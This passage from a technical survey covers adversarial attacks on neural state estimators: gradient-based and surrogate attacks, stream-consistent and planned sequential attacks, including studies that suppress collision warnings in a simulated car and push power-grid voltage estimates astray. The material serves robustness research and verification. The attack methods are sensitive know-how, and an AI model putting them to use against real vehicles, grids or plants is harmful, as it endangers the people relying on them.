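This refines the yes-or-no test for observability, which a system fails when $\sigma_{\min}$ is zero. A system with $\sigma_{\min} = 0.001$ passes, but an attacker can shift its estimate by a thousand times the size of the change in the measurements. For a nonlinear system, the derivatives of the observability map replace $\mathcal{O}$, and the floor varies from state to state. For example, a robot's position is harder to determine where the landmarks are badly placed.

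### The price of accuracy on unaltered readings

Common estimators are often worse than the floor. With eleven readings, the least-squares velocity is a weighted sum of the positions, with weights $-\tfrac{5}{11}, -\tfrac{4}{11}, \dots, \tfrac{5}{11}$. A cruder formula subtracts the first reading from the last and divides by the one second between them.

| Velocity formula | Largest error under attack (each reading changed by up to 5 cm) | Standard deviation under random noise (uniform, up to 5 cm) |
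|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.136 m/s | 0.028 m/s |
| Last reading minus first | 0.100 m/s | 0.041 m/s |

An attack causes the largest error when every change pushes the estimate in the same direction. The sizes of the weights then add up, to 2.73 for least squares and 2 for the endpoints. Random errors partly cancel, so their effect depends on the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which is 0.95 for least squares and 1.41 for the endpoints. Least squares spreads the weight over more readings, which reduces the error from noise but lets an attacker cause a larger one. Training on randomly noisy data reduces the typical error, so it tends to produce something like least squares, even though the worst error is 36% larger than with the endpoints.

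Accuracy can require sensitivity to small changes in the measurements, whatever the method. *The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) proves this for problems such as reconstructing an image from a medical scan. If a method is accurate on two different objects whose measurements are nearly the same, its output must change steeply between those measurements. The same applies to the cart. With three readings, carts moving at +0.5 and −0.5 m/s can give clean windows that differ by at most 0.1 m in any reading. An estimator with an error below 0.1 m/s on both must change its output by more than 0.8 m/s between them. Its Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how much the output can change per unit change of the input, is therefore at least 8 m/s per metre.

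In one experiment, Gottschling, Antun and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct an image both with and without a small tumour. The tumour had a magnitude of 0.4 but changed the measurements by only 0.0056, so a network that gets both images right must magnify that change about 70 times. Small changes to the measurements made the network add a missing tumour or remove a real one. A different architecture would not help, and neither would requiring the image to agree with the measurements. A typical scan in their account has 65,536 pixels but only 16,384 measurements, so many images share exactly the same data. This makes reconstructing a scan harder than estimating the state of an observable system, but when $\sigma_{\min}$ is very small, different states of such a system can produce nearly the same measurements.

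### Adversarially robust Kalman filtering

Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Tradeoffs in Robust State Estimation*, work out the conflict between accuracy and robustness for linear systems with Gaussian noise. Over a fixed window, a Kalman filter amounts to multiplying the stacked readings $Y$ by a matrix $L$. The usual aim is to minimise the standard risk, which is the mean squared error on unaltered readings. They define an adversarial risk as well:

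$$\mathrm{SR}(L) = \mathbb{E}\,\|x - LY\|_2^2, \qquad \mathrm{AR}(L) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le r} \|x - L(Y+\delta)\|_2^2\Big].$$

The maximum is inside the average, so this attacker chooses the change knowing the true state and all the noise in the window. A real attacker would know less, so AR is a safe upper estimate of the harm.

For most neural networks, nobody can compute the worst change exactly, but here it is possible. Let $e = x - LY$ be the error that noise has already caused. The attacker wants to make $\|e - L\delta\|_2$ as large as possible, and in the usual case the solution is

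$$\delta^* = -(\mu I - L^\top L)^{-1} L^\top e,$$

where $\mu$ is a single number, adjusted until $\delta^*$ uses up the whole budget. The attacker pushes the estimate further in the direction in which it is already wrong, and favours the patterns that $L$ magnifies most. (If the existing error hardly involves the most magnified pattern, the solution adds some of that pattern directly.) Once a program can compute the worst change, it can also find the $L$ with the lowest adversarial risk, because that problem has no false minima in which an optimiser could get stuck. Minimising $\mathrm{SR} + \lambda\,\mathrm{AR}$ for different values of $\lambda$ traces out the best available compromises.

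The harm is easiest to see when there is only one quantity to estimate. The matrix $L$ is then a single row $l$ of weights, the attacker adds $r\|l\|_2$ to the size of the existing error, and

$$\mathrm{AR} - \mathrm{SR} = 2r\,\|l\|_2\,\mathbb{E}|e| + r^2\|l\|_2^2.$$

When there are several quantities, Zhang and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds that differ only in the $r^2$ term. Large weights make an estimator vulnerable, and an estimator for a poorly observable system needs them because it has to magnify small differences between readings to tell the system's states apart.

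The observability gramian, $\mathcal{O}^\top\mathcal{O}$, measures observability, and its eigenvalues are the squares of the singular values of $\mathcal{O}$. For the ordinary Kalman filter, the lower bound on $\mathrm{AR} - \mathrm{SR}$ rises as the whole gramian shrinks, and the upper bound falls as the gramian's smallest eigenvalue grows. So attacks must do damage if every direction of the state is hard to observe, and can do only limited damage if every direction is easy to observe. The two bounds can be far apart when one direction is hard to observe and the others are easy, which is common in practice. When some direction is hard to observe, a noisier sensor can lower the upper bound, because a filter designed for a noisy sensor gives the measurements less weight.

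Simulations agree with the theory. Zhang and colleagues made a simulated two-variable system harder to observe by reducing the gramian's smallest eigenvalue from 1.22 to 0.58. Both risks rose, and lowering one now raised the other by more. They also gave a sensor a slow, wave-like drift that was not designed as an attack. The robust filter handled the drift far better than the ordinary Kalman filter, and better than an $\mathcal{H}_\infty$ filter, a classical design that guards against the worst disturbance without considering randomness. With plain Gaussian noise, the Kalman filter was the most accurate, as expected.

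Zhang and colleagues found the same compromise with a neural network. They trained one with two layers of ten neurons to estimate the initial state from six readings of a system much like the cart. It achieved roughly the same combinations of standard and adversarial risk as the best linear estimators. Its true adversarial risk may be higher, because they had to search for the worst change and could have missed it. The setting favoured linear methods, which are already optimal there when disturbances are purely random or purely worst-case. A network might do better on a nonlinear system.

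A follow-up paper, *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), studies estimators that run indefinitely. The attacker can disturb the motion as well as the readings but cannot foresee future noise. How much accuracy a robust estimator loses in ordinary conditions again depends on the observability gramian. When the estimate also drives a controller, the loss is greater still if the controller's commands only weakly affect some part of the state.

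### Why aligned changes do more than random ones

A trained network is not a fixed matrix, but it behaves almost like one for small enough changes. If $w$ is the window, then

$$F_\theta(w + \delta) \approx F_\theta(w) + J\delta.$$

Here $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each estimated quantity changes with each sensor value. One row of it, $a = (a_1, \dots, a_M)$, describes a single quantity such as forward velocity. The effect of a change then depends on how well it lines up with this row:

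- If the attacker may change each value by up to ε, the worst choice is $+\varepsilon$ wherever $a_i$ is positive and $-\varepsilon$ wherever it is negative. The error is $\varepsilon\,(|a_1| + \dots + |a_M|)$.
- If the attacker has a total-energy limit $r$, the worst change is proportional to $a$ itself. Sensor values with more influence get larger changes, and the error is $r\,\|a\|_2$.
- If each value changes by $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ at random, the errors partly cancel, and the typical (root-mean-square) error is only $\varepsilon\,\|a\|_2$.

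The ratio between the first and last of these is largest, at $\sqrt{M}$, when every value has the same influence. Suppose a network takes a one-second inertial window of 1,200 numbers, and each number moves its velocity estimate by 0.01 m/s per unit. Random changes of ±0.1 unit typically shift the estimate by 0.035 m/s, which might pass unnoticed. Changes of the same size shift it by 1.2 m/s if they all push the estimate in the same direction. A test with random noise can therefore underestimate the worst-case shift by a factor of about 35. For the 128-pixel runway images that Rober and colleagues attacked, the ratio could be as high as 11.

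When a network estimates several quantities at once, the largest possible error under a total-energy limit is $r$ times the largest singular value of $J$. The worst change points along the matching singular vector, which is the input direction that $J$ stretches most. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) uses this result for an exactly linear, simplified version of a network that predicts the future of a time series from a window of its past. Under a per-value limit, the worst change moves every value up or down by the full amount allowed, which gives $2^M$ combinations, too many to try one by one.

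Anand and Pappas also trained linear forecasters with different window lengths on a noisy sine wave, and the error under attack grew steadily with window length. For the cart, a longer window lowers the floor, which is the smallest error any estimator could achieve. Both results can hold because a trained estimator may put weight on every value it receives, so a longer window gives the attacker more to exploit. Their networks were forecasters, so the effect may differ in size in a state estimator.

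The Jacobian describes a network only near the measurement window where it was computed. Larger changes can switch neurons on or off and alter the Jacobian, so attackers usually recompute it as they change the readings.

### Directions that training leaves open

The Jacobian shows how sensitive a network is but not why. Some of the sensitivity is necessary because the estimate has to change when the cart really moves differently. The rest comes from how training works.

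Perfect windows of eleven readings from the coasting cart form a two-dimensional plane in an eleven-dimensional space. A change along the plane turns one perfect window into another, so it looks like a real difference in position or velocity. The error floor comes from changes of this sort. Nine further directions lead off the plane, and no motion of the cart produces them. An ideal estimator would ignore them, but a network that has seen only perfect windows has no reason to. Compare the formulas

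$$\hat{v} = y_{11} - y_1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat{v} = y_{11} - y_1 + 100\,(y_1 - 2y_2 + y_3).$$

The bracket is zero for every perfect window, so both formulas have zero training error. If an attacker can change each reading by 5 cm, the first formula is wrong by at most 0.1 m/s and the second by as much as 20 m/s.

Gradient descent can leave a network with a milder version of the second formula. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) proves this for networks that sort inputs into two classes and have one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Training starts from random weights, and each step adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights of the hidden neurons. If all the training inputs lie in a linear subspace, so do these additions,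 and the part of each neuron's weights perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random starting value.

They then calculate how much sensitivity this leaves. Suppose the network has $d$ input values and $m$ hidden neurons, the data leave $\ell$ directions unused, and $k$ neurons are active for the input in question. With high probability when $\ell$ is large, the part of the gradient that points off the subspace has a length of at least

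$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}.$$

With half the neurons active and half the directions unused, this is 0.35, and it does not shrink as the input grows. Melamed and colleagues also prove that, under further conditions, a small change off the subspace reverses the network's decision, and that the same direction works for every input, so an attacker would only have to find it once. These conditions are demanding because there must be far more unused directions than neurons. For a window of 1,200 values, their formula allows at most four hidden neurons. They regard this as a limitation of their proof, and in their experiments the same pattern appeared in deeper networks.

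A linear estimator for the cart shows the same effect on a smaller scale. Its eleven weights start at random values, each typically about 0.3 in size, and are trained on perfect windows. The part of the weights along the plane converges to the least-squares weights, whose length is 0.95, while training leaves the part off the plane unchanged. The combined length is typically about 1.3, so the worst error under a total-energy limit is nearly 40% larger than necessary. The leftover weights alone would not explain a very large failure in so small an estimator.

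Real sensor data are noisy, and the noise pushes windows off the plane. In the standard risk of Zhang and colleagues, sensor noise adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which discourages an estimator from reacting to patterns that carry no information. But training may take a long time to remove these reactions. According to *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024), training converges much more slowly in directions where the data vary little, which can leave classifiers vulnerable there. For plain gradient descent on a linear estimator, the speed in each direction is proportional to the variance of the data in that direction. If the cart's positions vary by about a metre and the noise is about 3 cm, the off-plane weights take roughly a thousand times as many steps to settle, and they would take even longer with a more precise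 sensor.

Smaller starting weights, or a penalty on large weights during training, reduce the leftover part. Melamed and colleagues tested smaller starting weights in the first layer of a three-layer network, using points on a 28-dimensional sphere placed in a 784-dimensional space, and handwritten digits reduced to 32 dimensions. An attacker then needed larger changes to succeed off the data subspace, but the smaller weights made almost no difference along it. This would be expected if the two kinds of change exploit different weaknesses. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) also treats the two kinds of attack separately, and links vulnerability to the gap between the number of input values and the number of dimensions the data actually occupy.

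State estimators differ from these classifiers in ways that could matter. They output continuous quantities and train on squared error, and the error-free measurement windows of a nonlinear system form a curved surface. Melamed and colleagues leave curved surfaces as an open problem. The argument about weights does not depend on the type of output, but a curved surface can span every direction, so training may leave no component of the weights entirely unchanged.

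Similar reasoning applies to neural Luenberger observers, which combine a fixed filter with a learned decoder. When a five-component filter tracks two state variables, the filter contents that correspond to true states form only a two-dimensional surface. Niazi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *KKL Observer Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems via Physics-Informed Learning*, point out that their accuracy guarantees cover the decoder only on this surface. They raise this because an observer starts with arbitrary filter contents and takes time to reach the surface. False readings can push the contents off the surface again.

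Niazi and colleagues also point out that choosing a faster filter increases sensitivity. The effect of a faster filter's starting value fades sooner, but the filter maps different states to values that are closer together, so the decoder needs a large Lipschitz constant to separate them. In the cart's two-filter observer, with decay rates of 1 and 2 per second, changes of up to 5 cm in the readings can shift the velocity estimate by at most 0.05 m/s. If both filters are ten times as fast, the maximum shift is 0.5 m/s. Training data cannot reduce this sensitivity, because the decoder in the example is already exact.

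The explanation based on unexplored directions is plausible for state estimators, but it rests mainly on theory and on experiments with classifiers. The small network that Zhang and colleagues trained is weak evidence either way. It showed no sign of being much more sensitive than linear estimators, but its readings were noisy in every direction and it was trained partly on attacks. A simulated system would allow a more direct test, since its model gives the surface of perfect windows. One could train an estimator on ordinary data, attack it with changes of equal size along and off that surface, and compare the errors. Large errors from changes off the surface would suggest a weakness that training could fix.

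## How perturbations are computed and what they have done to estimates

To exploit an estimator's sensitivity, an attacker has to work out how to change the readings. For a linear estimator, the signs of the weights determine which way to change each reading. For a neural network, attackers usually search with gradients, as training does, but they adjust the data to increase the error instead of adjusting the weights to reduce it.

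### Two objectives

Let $w$ be the window, $x$ the true state at its end and $\delta$ the list of changes. An untargeted attack looks for the largest error in any direction:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \|F_\theta(w+\delta) - x\|^2.$$

A targeted attack picks a false state $x^{\text{adv}}$ and brings the estimate as close to it as the budget allows:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \|F_\theta(w+\delta) - x^{\text{adv}}\|^2.$$

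For the cart, an untargeted attacker would accept any wrong velocity estimate, while a targeted attacker might want a stationary cart to appear to roll forwards at 0.3 m/s. An attacker who controls only some of the sensors sets the other entries of $\delta$ to zero. *An Adversarial Attacker for Neural Networks in Regression Problems* presents an attack that uses the network's Jacobian and can concentrate on a chosen subset of inputs. The attack caused larger errors than random changes did.

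The untargeted attack needs the true state, which the attacker may not know. The attacker can instead use the network's own estimate from the unaltered window and start from a small random change. Without that change, the objective starts at its minimum of zero, where the gradient is also zero and gives no direction. Alternatively, the attacker can push a single quantity one way, for example by maximising the estimated velocity.

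### One gradient step or many

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method for image classifiers. It has two steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the objective with respect to every sensor value in the window.
2. Add ε to each value whose gradient is positive and subtract ε from each value whose gradient is negative. (For a targeted attack, do the opposite.)

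The perturbation is $\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_w L)$, where $L$ is the objective. One backward pass through the network gives the whole gradient, so the attack takes about as much computation as processing one training example.

The method finds the exact worst-case change if the estimator is linear and the attacker wants to push one estimated quantity in one direction. The cart's three-reading velocity formula, $\hat{v} = 5\,(y_3 - y_1)$, has the gradient $(-5,\ 0,\ 5)$. An attacker who can change each reading by up to 5 cm therefore lowers the first by 5 cm and raises the last by 5 cm, which raises the velocity estimate by 0.5 m/s.

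A network's gradient changes as the readings change, so a single large step can miss the worst case. As *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out, the method's designers wanted it to be fast, not optimal. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead:

1. Start from a random change within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient at the altered window.
3. Move every value by a small amount α in the direction given by the sign of its gradient.
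4. Clip any change larger than ε back to ε.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the objective stops improving, then start again from another random change and keep the best result.

For the untargeted attack, steps 2 to 4 amount to

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_w L)\big).$$

A slightly nonlinear velocity estimator for the cart shows the difference:

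$$\hat{v} = 5\,(y_3 - y_1) + 10\,(y_1 - 2y_2 + y_3)^2.$$

The second term, like the extra term in the earlier linear example, is zero for every perfect window, but here its gradient is also zero. The one-step method therefore leaves the middle reading unchanged and produces an error of 0.5 m/s. PGD starts from a random change, where the second term usually has a nonzero gradient, so it also changes the middle reading and raises the error to 0.6 m/s, the true maximum.

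PGD has no general guarantee of finding the maximum. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how much the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of five images. The runs ended at changes that were far apart but gave very similar values of the objective, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but acknowledged that a much worse change could still exist in some isolated spot. Their experiments used image classifiers, and a state estimator could behave differently, so an error found by PGD shows only that the worst case is at least that bad.

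The one-step method always uses the whole budget, so a targeted attack meant to make the cart appear to move at 0.3 m/s makes it appear to move at 0.5 m/s. PGD can stop near the target.

### Attacking without the weights

Both methods need the network's gradient and therefore its weights. An attacker without the weights can train a substitute network, usually called a surrogate, on recorded readings and the real network's estimates from them. The attacker then computes a change using the surrogate's gradient and applies it to the real readings. This often works because networks trained on similar data tend to share weaknesses, even when their architectures differ. But the surrogate's gradient only approximates the real one, so such attacks are usually weaker. Mądry and colleagues trained a network that classifies small colour photographs to resist attacks. It classified 46% of the photographs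 correctly against their strongest attack and more than 64% against changes computed on other networks.

In a second approach, the attacker submits altered inputs to the network and observes the outputs, without access to its gradients. Changing one value at a time gives an estimate of the gradient, but each estimate takes about 1,200 trials for a one-second inertial window of 1,200 numbers. Evolutionary methods instead combine candidate changes and keep those that cause the largest errors. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (2026) uses one such method, differential evolution, against networks that infer conditions inside nuclear thermal-hydraulic equipment, and it succeeded against all four architectures tested. The paper argues that attackers will often need such methods because companies keep these networks' weights private and because gradients take a lot of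 computation for an output of 15,908 values.

Trial and error is harder against a running estimator. The attacker cannot submit the same window repeatedly, because a new reading arrives at every step and each trial goes into the live system. The attacker would probably need a copy of the estimator, perhaps from a device they bought.

### One stream, many windows

So far, the attacker could alter a whole window at once. A real estimator processes overlapping windows, and each reading appears in $N$ consecutive windows, first as the newest entry and finally as the oldest. The attacker can choose a reading's change only once, before delivering it, so the same change must remain in all $N$ windows, even if it helps the attack on the current window and hurts the attack on the next.

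Consecutive windows can overlap heavily. *Neural Inertial Odometry from Lie Events* (2025) describes a version of RoNIN that moves its window of 200 readings forward by five at a time, so each reading influences 40 velocity estimates.

For the cart's difference estimator, consistency limits a lasting attack severely. Let $d_t$ be the change to the reading at step $t$. The velocity error at that step is

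$$e_t = 5\,(d_t - d_{t-2}).$$

Over a run of $T$ steps, most of the changes cancel, since each one counts positively when its reading is the newest in the window and negatively when it is the oldest. Only those at the two ends of the run are left:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t = 5\,(d_T + d_{T-1} - d_0 - d_{-1}).$$

With a budget of 5 cm, the errors sum to at most $5 \times 4 \times 0.05 = 1.0$ m/s, however long the run, so the average error over 20 steps is at most 0.05 m/s. If the attacker could alter each window independently, every estimate could be 0.5 m/s too high, and the average error could also be 0.5 m/s. A test that attacks the windows one by one would therefore overstate the average error over 20 steps tenfold.

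This limit exists because the summed velocities, multiplied by the time step of 0.1 s, give the distance travelled, and an attacker who can move each reported position by only 5 cm can change the measured distance between two positions by at most 10 cm. The eleven-reading least-squares estimator has the same limit of 1.0 m/s.

The limit applies to lasting errors in one direction. An attacker who keeps lowering two readings and then raising the next two makes every velocity estimate wrong by 0.5 m/s, but the sign of the error flips every two steps. This would barely affect the distance travelled, though it could still disturb a controller that reacts to every estimate.

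Other estimators, including some linear ones, lack this protection. The total effect of a changed reading on a run of linear estimates is the change multiplied by the sum of the estimator's weights. This sum is zero for the velocity formula but one for the three-reading position formula, so adding 5 cm to every reading makes every position estimate 5 cm too high for as long as the attack continues.

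With a nonlinear estimator, the effect of a change depends on the other readings in the window, and the errors need not cancel. Suppose the attacker alternately adds and subtracts 5 cm, and the estimator is the nonlinear formula from earlier. The first and last changes in each window are equal, so the linear term has no error. But $y_1 - 2y_2 + y_3$ is off by either +0.2 m or −0.2 m, and squaring removes the sign, so every estimate is 0.4 m/s too high. The attack sustains a bias eight times as large as the 0.05 m/s average that the linear formula allows over 20 steps.

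A trained network could contain many such terms. Inertial networks may be especially prone to a lasting bias, because a small accelerometer offset resembles a real change in motion. Qiu and colleagues found their network sensitive to a constant offset even without an attacker.

PGD extends naturally to streams. The attacker sums the objective over all the windows in a run and optimises one change per reading. The gradient for each change then combines that change's effects on every window containing the reading. An attacker with a recording can optimise all the changes at once, but a live attacker has to choose each one before seeing the next reading.

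### Planning ahead

An attacker can make a later error larger by altering earlier readings. Suppose the attacker wants the cart's difference estimator to return too high a velocity at one moment. Adding 5 cm to the newest reading makes the estimate 0.25 m/s too high if the earlier readings are unaltered. If the attacker had also subtracted 5 cm from the reading two steps before, the estimate would be the full 0.5 m/s too high. However, that subtraction would make the estimate 0.25 m/s too low when the earlier reading arrives.

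Ma, Sharp and colleagues (2020), in *Sequential Attacks on Kalman Filter-based Forward Collision Warning Systems*, applied planning to a simulated car. A Kalman filter combines camera and radar measurements to track the vehicle ahead, and a red light tells the driver to brake when that vehicle is too close. The attacker knows the filter's parameters, can alter only the camera's distances and velocities, and sees each measurement as it arrives. At every step the attacker:

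1. predicts the coming measurements by running the filter's motion model forward without noise;
2. computes the smallest set of changes, from now until the end of the attack, that would produce the desired warning lights;
3. applies only the change for the current step, then plans again when the next measurement arrives.

Control engineers use the same procedure, called model predictive control, to steer machines.

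In one scenario, the car follows another that is 10 m/s slower. The attacker tries to suppress the first half-second of red lights, or ten simulation steps. The driver then brakes with 9.58 m left but needs 12.76 m to match the other car's speed, so the cars collide. The attack failed at one of the ten steps without preparation and succeeded at all ten with 1.25 s of preparation.

In the other scenario, the car ahead is pulling away, so there is no danger at first. The attacker tries to trigger a false red light so that the driver brakes and is hit by a car 7 m behind. Without preparation, the red light came three steps late and there was no collision. With 1.25 s of preparation, it came one step late and the cars collided.

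The changes in this study were large. In these comparisons, Ma and colleagues limited them only by keeping the reported distance between 0 and 75 m and the velocity within 30 m/s in either direction. When they did limit the size of the changes in the first scenario, the attack needed a limit of 18 (metres or metres per second) to succeed at every step. At 16 it succeeded at four steps out of ten, and at 14 it succeeded at none. With a tighter limit, the attacker also had to start earlier. The study is good evidence that timing matters for an estimator with memory, but it does not show that tiny changes can cause a crash.

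In *Learning-Based Vulnerability Analysis of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Khazraei, Hallyburton and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks beforehand to generate each change as the measurements arrive. They argue that a generator designed to avoid detection must account for its own earlier changes.

An attack that keeps pushing in one direction does not always make the error grow. *Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation* (2025) tests a learned estimator that feeds its predictions into later steps, which could let errors build up. The attacker makes 40 optimised changes per step across 50 sensors, always pushing the same way. After 150 steps, the normalised error was only $1.86 \times 10^{-4}$. However, the estimator included protection tuned for this attack, so an unprotected one might do much worse.

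### Electricity grids

Grid operators need to know the voltage at every bus, or network node, but have instruments at only some buses. The state consists of the magnitude and phase angle of each unmeasured voltage, and the readings include power consumption and the voltages at the instrumented buses. Neural networks suit local distribution grids because these grids have few instruments and their operators often lack an accurate electrical model.

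*Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based State Estimation in Power Distribution Systems* (Afrin and Ardakanian, 2023) is the most detailed study of attacks on such networks. Its main target combines the outputs of three 13-layer networks. It takes a snapshot of 210 values from a simulated 33-bus grid and returns 162 state variables. The attacker can read and alter every measurement and see the resulting estimates, but doesn't know the network's design or the electrical model. The attacker trains a surrogate on recorded measurements and states, then applies the one-step gradient-sign method to it.

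Afrin and Ardakanian also tried a version of the attack that leaves out measurements that normally vary little, because changes to them are easier to notice. This let them raise ε from 0.11 to 0.3 without being detected more often. They also attacked two other estimators, a convolutional network and a nearest-neighbour method, which looks up similar past measurements and uses the states recorded with them.

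| Estimator (all take one snapshot) | Attacker's knowledge | Error before | Error after, ε = 0.11 on all measurements | Error after, ε = 0.3 on selected measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three combined networks | The network itself | 0.00003 | 0.38 | 1.02 |
| Three combined networks | Surrogate only | 0.00003 | 0.12 to 0.31 | 0.22 to 0.70 |
| Convolutional network | The network itself | 0.003 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
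| Convolutional network | Surrogate only | 0.003 | 0.03 to 0.04 | 0.04 to 0.05 |
| Nearest-neighbour method | Surrogate only | 0.0008 | 0.03 to 0.11 | 0.09 to 0.23 |

The errors are root-mean-square values over voltages and phase angles together. An attacker using a surrogate against the combined networks caused between about a fifth and four fifths of the error possible with access to the network itself. Hiding the weights therefore helped somewhat but did not come close to preventing the attack.

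The estimator that was most accurate on unaltered data had the largest errors under attack. This fits the conflict between accuracy and robustness that Zhang and colleagues worked out for linear systems, although three estimators are too few to establish a pattern. The nearest-neighbour method has no weights trained by gradient descent, yet measurement changes computed on neural networks raised its error at least 37-fold. Some of the vulnerability may therefore come from the measurements rather than from the way neural networks learn.

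It is hard to judge how small these changes were because Afrin and Ardakanian give no units for ε and apply the same value to power consumption and voltage, which have very different scales. An ε of 0.3 could be trivial for one and very large for the other. The combined networks' error rose 4,000-fold even in the mildest case, in large part because the data came from a simulator, which made the starting error tiny.

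The errors affected decisions. With unaltered data, the combined networks identified almost every case of a voltage outside its permitted range. Under attack, the share of correct decisions fell to between 36% and 80%, depending on the surrogate and the version of the attack. A larger estimation error did not always mean more wrong decisions, because raising the estimate of a voltage that is already too high does not change the decision. In a simulated day of automatic voltage control, the attack with ε = 0.3 caused 74 unnecessary adjustments and 23 voltage violations.

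An attacker who wants to cause a particular kind of damage has to control the direction of the error. In *On Brittleness of Data-Driven Distribution System State Estimation to Targeted Attacks* (2024), Afrin and Ardakanian tried to make the same combined networks overestimate voltages. They chose false target voltages 3% to 4% above the nominal level and changed the measurements with one gradient-sign step towards those targets, with ε = 0.08. Most estimates rose when the attacker had access to the network itself, but when the attacker used a surrogate, the estimates moved in both directions and the attack failed. A surrogate may therefore be accurate enough to cause large errors but not to control their direction.

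Even with access to the network itself, the attacker had poor control over the size of the error. At a larger ε, some estimates reached about 15% above nominal although the targets had not changed. This could be because the one-step method uses the whole budget, and PGD might have stopped closer to the target.

The same study tested an older attack designed for conventional estimators, which uses the grid's electrical model to compute the measurements that a chosen false state would produce. The conventional estimator moved to the false state as intended, but the neural network's estimates moved in both directions by unpredictable amounts. A change that perfectly mimics another state in a simplified linear model can evidently have a quite different effect on a network trained on realistic data.

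Newer studies mostly test whether physical knowledge makes grid estimators more resistant to attack. Falas, Asprou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Power System State Estimation using Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, trained a network to respect physical laws as well as match known states. When an attacker manipulated data at one critical bus, this network was up to about 93% more accurate than an equivalent plain network. Falas, Asprou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Without Adversarial Training*, moved to a 118-bus system and to attacks that use a grid model to keep false measurements physically plausible. Letting training adjust the balance between the data and the physics reduced the overall error by 55% compared with a fixed balance. Both percentages compare one estimator with another, so neither measures how much error the attacks added.

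Some tests described as attacks involve no optimisation. *Learning a Generalized Model for Substation Level Voltage Estimation in Distribution Networks* (2025) adds random noise and a constant offset to at most 6% of the measurements, chosen at random. The paper rightly treats the result as an upper bound on resilience, because changes computed against the network could do much more damage.

### Industrial soft sensors

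Factories use soft sensors, programs that infer quantities no instrument can measure reliably in the heat or corrosion of the process. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural-Network-Based Soft Sensors* (2022) introduced an early attack on them that directly targets the network's output. Its experiments involved an ammonia plant, where a false estimate could lead operators to lower the reaction temperature unnecessarily.

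Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Enhancement for Deep Learning-Based Soft Sensors*, compared this attack with three others on a network used in growing silicon crystals. The network estimates the ratio of the crystal's pulling speed to the temperature gradient where the crystal solidifies. This ratio affects the number of defects. The network's input is a snapshot of eight values, including heater power, crystal diameter and rotation speed, each scaled to between 0 and 1.

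The attacker does not know the network's weights, so they train a smaller surrogate on intercepted data. They also do not know the true ratio, so they change the inputs to move the surrogate's output towards the prediction of a separate physics-based model. An operator who used that model as a check would then see little discrepancy. The attack takes 20 steps of 0.0025, which limits the total change to each input to 0.05, or 5% of its range.

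Guo and colleagues' main contribution to the attack is momentum, which makes each step also use earlier gradients. With momentum, successive gradients on the surrogate pointed in almost the same direction, whereas before they tended to point in partly opposite directions and the search repeatedly backtracked.

On unaltered data, the network's mean absolute error was 0.0012. The attack with momentum raised it to 0.0031, a similar attack without momentum to 0.0041, and the 2022 attack to 0.0114. Guo and colleagues nevertheless consider their own attack the strongest, because its false estimates stayed closest to the physics-based model. They consider the 2022 attack less practical because it shifts the estimates so conspicuously.

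These increases, of roughly 2.6 to 9.5 times, are much smaller than those in the grid study. The two studies differ in their perturbation budgets, error measures and starting accuracy, so the comparison does not show that soft sensors are safer. An attacker also has fewer small changes to add up with eight inputs than with 210.

The grid and crystal estimators use snapshots, so each reading affects only one estimate and the attacker can choose new changes each time. The errors in these studies therefore do not carry over directly to an estimator that uses a window, where the attacker has more values to alter but must keep the changes consistent from one window to the next.

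## Measuring and bounding the worst-case error

An attack gives a lower limit on the worst-case error, and a verified bound gives an upper limit. If an attacker finds a permitted change that makes a velocity estimate wrong by 0.6 m/s, the worst-case error is at least 0.6 m/s. A verified bound is a computed range that provably contains the network's output for every permitted change, so no permitted change can cause an error larger than that range allows. When the two limits are close, an engineer knows the worst-case error almost exactly.

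The slightly nonlinear velocity estimator for the cart, $\hat{v} = 5\,(y_3 - y_1) + 10\,(y_1 - 2y_2 + y_3)^2$, is simple enough to check by hand. If each reading in a perfect window can change by up to 5 cm, the true worst-case error is 0.6 m/s, which PGD finds. Bounding the two terms separately gives an upper limit. The first can shift by at most 0.5 m/s and the second by at most 0.4 m/s, so the error cannot exceed 0.9 m/s. This limit is higher than the true worst case because no single set of changes maximizes both terms.

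Testing with random noise measures neither limit. If the noise is spread evenly between −5 and 5 cm, this estimator's typical (root-mean-square) error is about 0.22 m/s. More trials make that figure more precise but do not move it towards 0.6 m/s.

A small error under attack is also weak evidence of robustness, because the attack may have failed to find the worst case. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) describe a network that classifies handwritten digits. PGD, with 200 steps and ten random starts, could not change the network's answer for an image of an eight. An exhaustive search found a change within the same size limit that made the network classify the image as a two.

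### Three ways to bound a network

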